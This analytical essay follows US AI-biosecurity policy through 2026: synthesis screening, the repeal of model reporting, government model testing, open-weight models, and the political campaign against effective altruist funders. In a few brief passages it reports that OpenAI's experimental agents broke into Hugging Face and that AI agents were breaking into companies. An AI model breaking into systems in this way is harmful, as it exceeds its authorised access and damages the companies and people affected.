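Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its Claude models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. If its account is right, some people with scientific training are interested in using AI for such research, which the studies of novices could not have shown. The account does not show that Claude would have enabled them to succeed. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project or released a pathogen on its own, but that is little evidence about the risk from people who use AI as an assistant.

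Steph Batalis of CSET, an Open Philanthropy grantee, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Attacks are so rare that even if AI doubled their frequency, the record might not show it for decades.

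## Which AI-bio policies survived

By December 2026, synthesis screening was the only part of the AI-bio agenda with stronger federal rules than at the end of 2024. President Trump had ended the reporting rules on his first day back in office. Government testing of AI models continued under a new name, but companies could decline to take part. Neither Biden nor Trump had restricted open-weight models or required licences for new ones.

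For most of these policies, the election, industry lobbying or the state of the evidence explains the outcome better than the attacks on Open Philanthropy's network by journalists and Senator Cruz, although those attacks came first.

### Model reporting after the repeal

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other orders. AI companies no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs and computing clusters, or about the results of testing whether their models helped with biological weapons. Three days later Trump signed his own AI order, which is reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It describes some existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not claim that Biden's officials had exaggerated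 the biological danger.

Two states have since replaced part of what was lost. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

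These laws are a weaker source of information than the order was. Under the order, companies sent their test results to federal officials, who could compare them with classified intelligence. California's law relies much more on documents that companies write for the public. It also omits the order's far lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, so it probably does not cover specialised models of genes or proteins, however capable they are.

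The state laws may not last either. Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state laws on AI.

### The federal order of June 2026

Trump partly returned to federal testing of AI models with an order on 2 June 2026, but only of their hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers, who may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

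The order does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The omission is striking because by then Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they could not rule out that some of their models gave novices serious help. The order does not explain it. Officials may have found hacking easier to measure, since they can test it entirely on computers, whereas the one large trial of practical biology took eight weeks in a laboratory. They may also have been more worried about hacking.

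Industry opposition affected the order. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

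Before the May draft, some administration officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes the final text as explicitly forbidding this. The clause is narrower, stating only that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Congress or a later president could still require either.

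### Synthesis screening

The government was working on synthesis screening years before chatbots became a concern. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a history that RAND lists among its external publications, the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and DNA makers turned it into industry standards, which they updated in 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft revision of the guidance in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. HHS released the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), on 13 October 2023, the day of Politico's first article and 17 days before Biden's order.

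In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the framework that Biden's order had called for. It made screening a condition of federal research money. OSTP presented the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as AI policy, writing that it "helps manage the risks of AI". That link to AI could have ended the framework when Trump revoked Biden's order.

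Instead, Trump made gene synthesis screening part of his policy on biological research. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, which was mainly about gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Many Republicans suspect such research caused the COVID pandemic. The order required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) adds that officials had 180 days to propose legislation for buyers without federal funding. EBRC's *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025), from a consortium of biology researchers, strongly supported the order's call for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening.

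The administration then missed its own deadline by 15 months. The RAND-listed history describes the future of screening in this period as "uncertain". In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, was still asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules and what powers it needed from Congress (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Companies had trouble finding out what they were supposed to do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned on 2 October that in eleven days they would have to start catching sequences with dangerous functions, even those that resembled nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

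The replacement finally appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as stricter than the 2024 framework in several ways:

- **Suppliers:** People with federal life-sciences funding may buy only from certified suppliers. These must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), and keep records for at least eight years.
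- **Verification:** NIST will set the standards and test the screening systems. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves.
- **Benchtop machines:** A machine that prints DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- **Penalties:** Violators can lose their federal funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

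On paper, this is considerably stronger. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, four years after Biden's order, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, says the administration had earlier proposed cutting NIST's budget. The journal Science reported "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

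AI also makes screening harder. CSIS warned that screening orders against a fixed list of known dangers will probably miss some harmful sequences that future AI tools design, though it acknowledged that such designs were well beyond the AI systems of 2025. The new policy puts NIST in charge of the list and the method for deciding which sequences are of concern, so NIST can update both if it has the staff.

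The largest gap is that the policy covers only people who take federal research money. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Only Congress can readily close this gap, and it has not. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says the bill would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

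Neither bill had passed by mid-November. By then, NTI was urging Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed before that term begins will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Campaigners for screening do not think they have won yet. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the laboratory trial. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants the price and inconvenience for legitimate customers to stay low.

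### Government testing

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept the work that most resembled the AI-bio agenda, which was testing AI models for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.

Several companies and think tanks had asked the administration to keep the institute. Just Security, a law and policy journal, summarised their comments in early 2025. Anthropic wanted the institute to have legal authority to test models for threats to national security. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" for AI companies to deal with the government. Although the Center for Data Innovation opposed undue restrictions on open models, it wanted to "preserve but refocus" the institute, partly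 because states might otherwise write conflicting rules.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the testing further support by encouraging CAISI and other agencies to evaluate models for biological and other security risks, according to CSIS. It also called for stricter synthesis screening and a way for DNA makers to share data. Its introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio in the copy Ernest Chiang posted online. Sacks therefore put his name to a plan that took AI-bio risk seriously, less than a year before he reportedly helped delay the broader version of Trump's 2026 order.

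CAISI's position is still weak. The House bill that would have given the institute a legal basis lapsed at the end of 2024, so Lutnick could remake it without asking Congress. CSIS called NIST and CAISI's work against bioterrorism "unique and urgently needed", but warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened it. The June 2026 order gave the NSA the leading role in cyber testing. It required officials to consult the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISI, a requirement that BGR notes was missing from the May draft.

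A July 2026 policy took a similarly cautious approach to AI and biology. It banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research and replaced Biden's 2024 rules on risky experiments, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains. On AI, it only asked OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments, including biological research done entirely on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that it did not ban using AI in hazardous projects. Monitoring is a modest response, but it means the administration still regarded AI-bio risk as the government's business.

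### Open-weight models and licensing

Limits on open-weight models had their best chance under Biden, whose executive order asked the Commerce Department for advice on them. In July 2024 the department recommended monitoring the risks without restricting releases for the time being. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. That was a sensible reading of the studies available at the time. RAND's trial had found no average benefit from using AI, and OpenAI's had found at most a mild one, even among biologists using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Both trials were too small to settle the matter.

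Trump went further and promoted open models. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a law firm's summary, lists encouraging open-source and open-weight AI among the plan's aims. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees agreed with him. CSET told the White House in 2025 that the government should support the release of open-source models because they let organisations with less money take part in AI development.

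CSET and others also argued that if American companies stopped releasing open models, Chinese companies would supply the rest of the world. CSIS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2025 that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out dangerous biological information. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, so his claim needs checking. If he was right, open-weight models were more worrying than in 2023, but restrictions on American ones, unlike synthesis screening, would also have achieved less because anyone could have downloaded R1 instead.

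The last serious attempt at licensing was a Senate bill that Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most powerful models and guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Congress did not vote on the bill before its term ended weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate.

| Policy | End of 2024 | December 2026 | Who carried it |
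|---|---|---|---|
| Model reporting | Required under Biden's order | No general federal duty; narrower duties in California, and in New York from January 2027 | State legislators |
| Synthesis screening | A condition of federal research funding, under the 2024 framework | Stricter policy issued, in full force from October 2027; bills to cover private buyers not passed | Trump's White House, Cotton and other members of Congress, DNA makers, biosecurity groups |
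| Government testing | AI Safety Institute, with voluntary agreements | CAISI, still voluntary; the 2026 order adds voluntary cyber testing only | Commerce Department, AI companies |
| Limits on open-weight models | Commerce Department advised monitoring | Federal policy encourages open models | No strong sponsor in federal government |
| Licensing | Romney's bill pending | No federal licence; the 2026 order does not authorise one | Romney's group, until January 2025 |

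### Did the backlash cause the losses?

The timing suggests that the attacks were not enough to end these policies. Just over 15 months passed between Politico's first article and Trump's repeal of the executive order, and the Biden administration does not appear to have withdrawn any of the order's biological provisions in that time. It issued the screening framework four months after Politico reported RAND's part in the order, and it expanded the AI Safety Institute that spring despite the House Science Committee's letter.

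The stated reasons support the same conclusion. No official appears to have cited Open Philanthropy's money as a reason for dropping any part of the agenda. Trump's January 2025 order cites barriers to innovation and ideological bias, his June 2026 order cites "overly burdensome regulation", and Lutnick complained of censorship. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, and a president who revokes dozens of orders in one day hardly needs a separate reason for each. But Cruz had spent months publicising the network's funding, and the administration could easily have mentioned it if it thought the funding mattered.

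The choice of policies is also hard to explain as punishment of the network. Open Philanthropy's grantees had been campaigning on biological weapons for years, so an administration that wanted to get rid of their ideas would probably have dropped their biological weapons policies first. Trump instead tightened synthesis screening and kept the testing of models for biological risks.

The Trump administration was at least as hostile to the causes of the network's academic critics. In its AI Action Plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had argued that fear of catastrophe would crowd out action on present harms. When Trump revoked Biden's executive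 order, federal action on those harms became less likely too.

The backlash may still have contributed indirectly to the repeal of Biden's order. Cruz and The Federalist linked the network with censorship, and the complaint about "ideological bias" in Trump's order resembles theirs. Stories about fellows funded by a billionaire may also have made Republicans less willing to defend parts of Biden's order that they had once liked. But Republicans had legal and economic objections to the order before Cruz began his inquiries, and they promised in their 2024 platform to repeal all of it. A Republican president would very probably have repealed it even if nobody had written about Open Philanthropy.

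### The election, industry and the evidence

The election best explains the loss of federal reporting, and industry opposition best explains the weakness of what followed in 2026. But the technology companies supported some rules. On 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed his order, an open letter called for mandatory synthesis screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) says that biologists, security experts and former White House officials signed it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) adds that leaders of DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. AI companies can point to synthesis screening when people ask what might stop a user their own safeguards have missed.

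DNA makers' support is more surprising, because they would have to pay for screening. But careful companies already pay for checks that their cheaper rivals skip, and a law would make those rivals pay too. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, recommends mandatory screening as a competitive advantage for companies that meet American standards.

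In 2023 critics made much the same objection to AI licensing, saying that it would protect the leading companies from competition. The objection deserves an answer for DNA synthesis screening too, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself, among the risks. But screening a DNA order is a much smaller burden than getting a government licence to build a product, so it should keep fewer newcomers out.

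A lack of evidence best explains why limits on open-weight models failed. The Commerce Department gave that reason when it advised against restrictions while Biden was still president. Politics became more important later, after Trump's government decided to promote open models. By then, better evidence of danger was unlikely to revive the proposal soon.

The evidence poorly explains why the model reporting requirement ended. Trump ended it when the published research was at its most reassuring, a month after Peppin and colleagues had found no immediate risk from existing models, but he did not cite that research. The federal government also did not restore the requirement when models improved and the companies raised their own ratings. Weak evidence would also have been an odd reason to end reporting, which was meant to give officials more evidence.

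Uncertainty about AI matters much less for synthesis screening. In June 2025 more than 50 experts met in Washington, including officials from the national biotechnology commission and staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants thought the testing of AI models was falling behind the models. One observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had used models created in 2022. They disagreed about how much AI helps an attacker, but regarded measures outside the models, such as synthesis screening, as the most practical available. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, paid for the meeting, so the guest list may have favoured people who were already worried.

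### Support from outside the network

A sceptic could answer that screening survived because the network was still influential. Many supporters of screening have ties to Open Philanthropy or sympathise with its aims. Hopkins credits the policy's momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents, but she works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in the field. FAI, which helped to organise the open letter, employs Samuel Hammond, who had defended the movement to Politico. Anthropic has even closer links to Open Philanthropy's circle.

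Other supporters came to back screening independently. The health department issued its first screening guidance years before Open Philanthropy made its first large biosecurity grant. CSIS notes that the first Trump administration's 2018 biodefense strategy promised measures to impede the misuse of the life sciences. The second Trump administration included screening in an order about laboratory research that Republicans wanted for their own reasons. DNA makers began screening under their own standards well before the AI debate. Cotton's sponsorship is harder to explain, because senators seldom say who brought them a bill.

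Open Philanthropy probably helped keep screening on the agenda by paying for specialists who could draft proposals and answer technical questions. But those specialists were recommending a practice that the health department already advised and many DNA makers already followed. Licensing, by contrast, would have needed a new law, a new regulator and the consent of an industry that was divided about it.

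## What happened to the funder and its grantees

An organisation can lose a policy fight without losing credibility, and may still be the first place a Senate office calls for advice. If it did lose credibility, offices would refuse its fellows, funders and government clients would withdraw, committees would invite other witnesses, staff would leave, and people outside its network would stop using its work.

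All of these measures are imperfect. Republicans took over the White House and the Senate in January 2025 and would have wanted different witnesses regardless of the backlash. A new grant from Open Philanthropy shows only that it still trusted the grantee. Demand for people who understood AI rose so fast after 2022 that an organisation could lose respect and still grow. The best evidence is therefore the behaviour of people who had no reason to like effective altruism.

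### Horizon's fellows

Horizon did well by that standard. Two members of its first class, in 2022, went to Congress. By November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had also recruited Horizon fellows. The Examiner presented this as evidence of worrying influence, so it had no motive to make Horizon look popular.

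Some of these placements came before Politico's investigation, since Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds already had Horizon fellows in October 2023. The totals do not show how many offices signed up afterwards. Still, the investigation had evidently not led Republicans to avoid the programme.

Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. The figures presumably came from Horizon. The page names Antony Blinken as secretary of state, so it probably dates from before late January 2025, when only the earliest classes had finished. "Policy" includes think tanks, so a fellow who left a federal agency for a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds would count as having stayed. Founders Pledge called it "too early to confidently evaluate" how the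 fellowship affects careers.

Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reported that TechCongress, the older fellowship for technologists, was in its eleventh year and had placed 140 people in congressional offices. Its founder, Travis Moore, said that two-thirds of its graduates had moved into public service or nonprofits. That is lower than Horizon's rate, which will probably fall as its early fellows get further into their careers.

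The Examiner reports that Horizon's main donor, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, the year of the first attacks. Some or all of that money may have arrived before Politico's article that October.

### RAND, CSET and Johns Hopkins

There is more evidence about the people and work of the three older institutions than about their budgets. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in 2024, after the argument over the executive order, so it had not cut RAND off. CSET's two big grants and the March 2023 grant to Johns Hopkins came before the critical articles, so they don't show how the criticism affected either center's funding.

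Jason Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026, two and a half years after RAND employees had complained about its work on AI. In September 2025 Fox News Digital portrayed him as a serious opponent of the president in an article that George Magazine reposted as *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism".

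Fox's warning to its readers about RAND's chief executive suggests that he had influence in Washington. But if Republicans come to see him as an enemy of their president's agenda, that will hurt RAND, which depends on both parties' trust, even if it has not yet lost any contracts.

All three institutions were still contributing to the debate in 2025 and 2026. CSET advised the White House on its AI plan, RAND staff helped reanalyse the large laboratory trial, and a Johns Hopkins researcher published on synthesis screening. Their continued involvement does not show that sceptics trusted them.

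The most striking use of a grantee's work came after OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. OpenAI was in serious trouble and chose a grantee to examine its own systems, which is good evidence of the network's standing in AI safety, although OpenAI had once been a grantee itself. The episode has no bearing on the network's standing in biosecurity, because Redwood was investigating rogue software.

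### What the network changed

The change most clearly linked to criticism came in 2025, when Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity. The Washington Examiner says he did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, which is close to what Politico's sources had alleged in 2023.

The transfer solved only part of the problem. Moskovitz can no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, but his charity can, and it pays people who work on rules for Anthropic. Much of the field may soon face the same problem. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan pointed out that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies would then depend on how highly investors valued them. An investigator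 whose next grant depends on the share price of the company under investigation has a conflict of interest at least as awkward as the one people worried about in 2023, that a donor might gain from a rule.

The reasons for the new name are less clear. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That same month, the Examiner attacked Horizon, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, attacked effective altruist donors. These attacks were not the cause, because an organisation of that size can't choose and launch a new name in a couple of weeks. Older criticism could have contributed, but that is only an inference. If the aim was to escape the old associations, it failed, because Axios and the Spanish news agency EFE were both still giving the old name alongside the new one in September 2026.

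Many people had also stopped calling themselves effective altruists. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, attributes this to scandals in the movement, above all Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall, and does not mention the dispute over biological weapons. It adds that the ideas persisted after people dropped the label, citing the $1.25 billion that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out in 2025.

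Anthropic's leaders have been especially keen to distance themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario has said he is not a member. An AFP explainer in The Standard observed that his personal and professional circle is nevertheless "entwined" with the movement. These accounts are compatible, but they don't establish whether the movement has influenced the company's policies.

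Disclosure changed the least. Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" spanned the ideological spectrum and that it took no policy positions, but millions of dollars of its money had come through funds that do not have to name their donors. Banks's office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped write a bill. Two years earlier, Richard Blumenthal's office had declined to answer nearly the same question.

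Horizon has at least become more open about its methods. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, discussed them at length with Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, and Horizon started a public newsletter with advice on technology policy careers. Such openness would be unlikely from an organisation trying to infiltrate Washington quietly.

### The charges return, November 2025 to May 2026

In 2023, critics said Horizon's fellows were steering Congress towards licences for AI models. The Examiner made the same complaint in an article about Horizon on 6 November 2025, this time about export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support.

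The Examiner took two examples from Horizon's own profiles. One fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers those controls, had studied whether they could "mitigate converged AI and bio risks". That phrase was the article's only reference to biology. Both fellows received offers to continue working in government.

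The Examiner focused on Banks's GAIN AI Act, a bill introduced in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Examiner did not show that the Horizon fellow had written any of it. A source close to Horizon said that the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation of AI.

Much of the article reused material from Politico's 2023 investigation, including Tim Stretton's criticism, Horizon's reply, and an apparent mistake about how the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) applies to Congress.

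Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune on 10 November that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors. This went much further than critics in 2023, who had accused the movement of trying to influence a few dozen officials. The theory is also a convenient way to dismiss public opinion, because people may distrust AI for reasons of their own, such as fear for their jobs.

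Suspicion then spread to the press. On 14 November the Washington Examiner published an article about a media fellowship funded by technology donors. According to a repost, Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), the New York Post claimed in May 2026 that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms. The Post had used similar language in 2024 about fellows in Biden's White House.

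The Examiner returned to the subject of government staffing in April 2026 with documents on Benjamin Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House. The documents were new evidence, but the Examiner's argument from them was weak. It linked Moskovitz's money in CSET and Anthropic to Buchanan's work on limiting chip exports, a policy Anthropic later supported. But Anthropic was a new company when Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, and the letter the Examiner cites as evidence of Anthropic's support is from 2025.

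Buchanan replied that he had spent his career trying to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI. He added that both Trump and Biden had used the IPA to hire AI experts. This second point makes it harder to portray the law as a device for getting effective altruists into a Democratic administration, but it does not answer the complaint that the public cannot easily find out who has entered government this way.

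Buchanan's record also fits badly with the accusation in Erwin's commentary for the Daily Caller News Foundation, *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, which compared the movement to hippies who had wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons. Yet the Examiner was criticising people in the same movement for backing export controls meant to hold China back. The two complaints are not strictly contradictory, since someone could favour both slower American development and fewer chips for China, but nobody who wanted China to win would start by cutting off its chips.

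By May 2026 some of Trump's supporters were asking for tighter AI rules. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had signed a letter from a campaign called Humans First. They wanted Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies released them, which went further than anything in Biden's executive order. The article also quoted an accusation that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". This is ordinary lobbying, and opponents of AI rules do it too.

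### The campaign of autumn 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was the first of several events that turned scattered attacks into a government campaign. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed it.

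Within days the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Axios). Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that talk of AI taking over was a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described a wider social media effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

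According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump wrote, without naming anyone, that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, and that the public would soon learn they were working for people who did not have America's interests at heart. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported for EFE, in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism.

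In the week of 21 September a memo attacking the movement began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it for Axios, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The memo was therefore an argument addressed to the administration, not a statement of its policy, though many accounts call it a White House memo.

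The memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also accused the movement of putting possible machine minds ahead of Americans. A section called "The Anthropic knot" covered the Amodeis' ties to the movement, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. The memo also raised abortion and veganism but did not link them directly to Dario Amodei.

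Some of this caricatures real views. Many effective altruists think a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, and some worry about the welfare of shrimp. But someone's opinion of shrimp isn't evidence of whether they are right about AI.

Curi and Caputo also reported that some of Anthropic's staff had asked months earlier about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and that White House officials had advised against it. One senior official explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. This was a setback for Anthropic, but there is no sign that it reduced RAND's or Horizon's access.

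The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed case that the calls for a slowdown were coordinated. It noted that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. It also linked the movement's donors to two nonprofits that helped organise an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies, and to the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

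The timing suggests that Coxon planned his publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. But several of the links are weak. The Review treated having an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as evidence, though anyone can open one. It wrote that the movement had "manipulated" a security incident, but OpenAI itself had disclosed it. The Review also conceded that the slowdown its targets wanted might reduce the danger.

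There is little sign that the campaign changed many minds. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and said that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. The attacks may not have caused this, since AI agents had recently been breaking into companies, which would worry people who had never heard of effective altruism.

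### The movement's replies

In 2023 the network's spokespeople answered specific questions about who chose the fellows and who owned shares in what. By 2026 critics were attacking the movement's character, and most of the replies addressed that instead. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and he saw the attention as a chance to explain them better (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

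Robinson also argued that it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development had for years received much more of the movement's money. This is a fair answer to the memo, which treated the movement as a single plot, but it does little to address concerns about Washington, where the people paid to work on policy were mostly concerned with AI and biosecurity.

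Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of the charity platform Giving What We Can, said it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader makes a central conspiracy less likely, but it also means nobody can promise on the movement's behalf to disclose donors or protect dissenting researchers, two of the more reasonable things critics wanted in 2023.

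In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote that he at first thought the Defense Department's post was satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness, and cited the charity evaluator GiveWell's own estimate that donations to its recommended charities would save more than 340,000 lives. Even if the estimate is right, saving lives from malaria does not make someone a reliable judge of AI.

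Robinson said the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, and mentioned attendance at a conference in New York in October. This is an insider's impression, but it fits the movement's own account of its troubles, in which FTX's collapse did far more damage than anything Politico published about biological weapons.

An Economist leader, republished in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, called the attacks a sign of effective altruism's influence and praised the movement's record of predicting rapid progress in AI. It also said the movement was dangerous and that, by helping to start rival AI companies, effective altruists had probably sped up the technology they feared. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* was harsher, arguing that the movement's reasoning gives very rich people a moral excuse for accumulating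 money and power. Criticism from the left continued, but it no longer defined the debate in Washington.

### From biological weapons to the pace of AI

| | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main accusers | Journalists, AI-ethics scholars, some biosecurity researchers, Senator Cruz | Trump officials and allies, conservative media |
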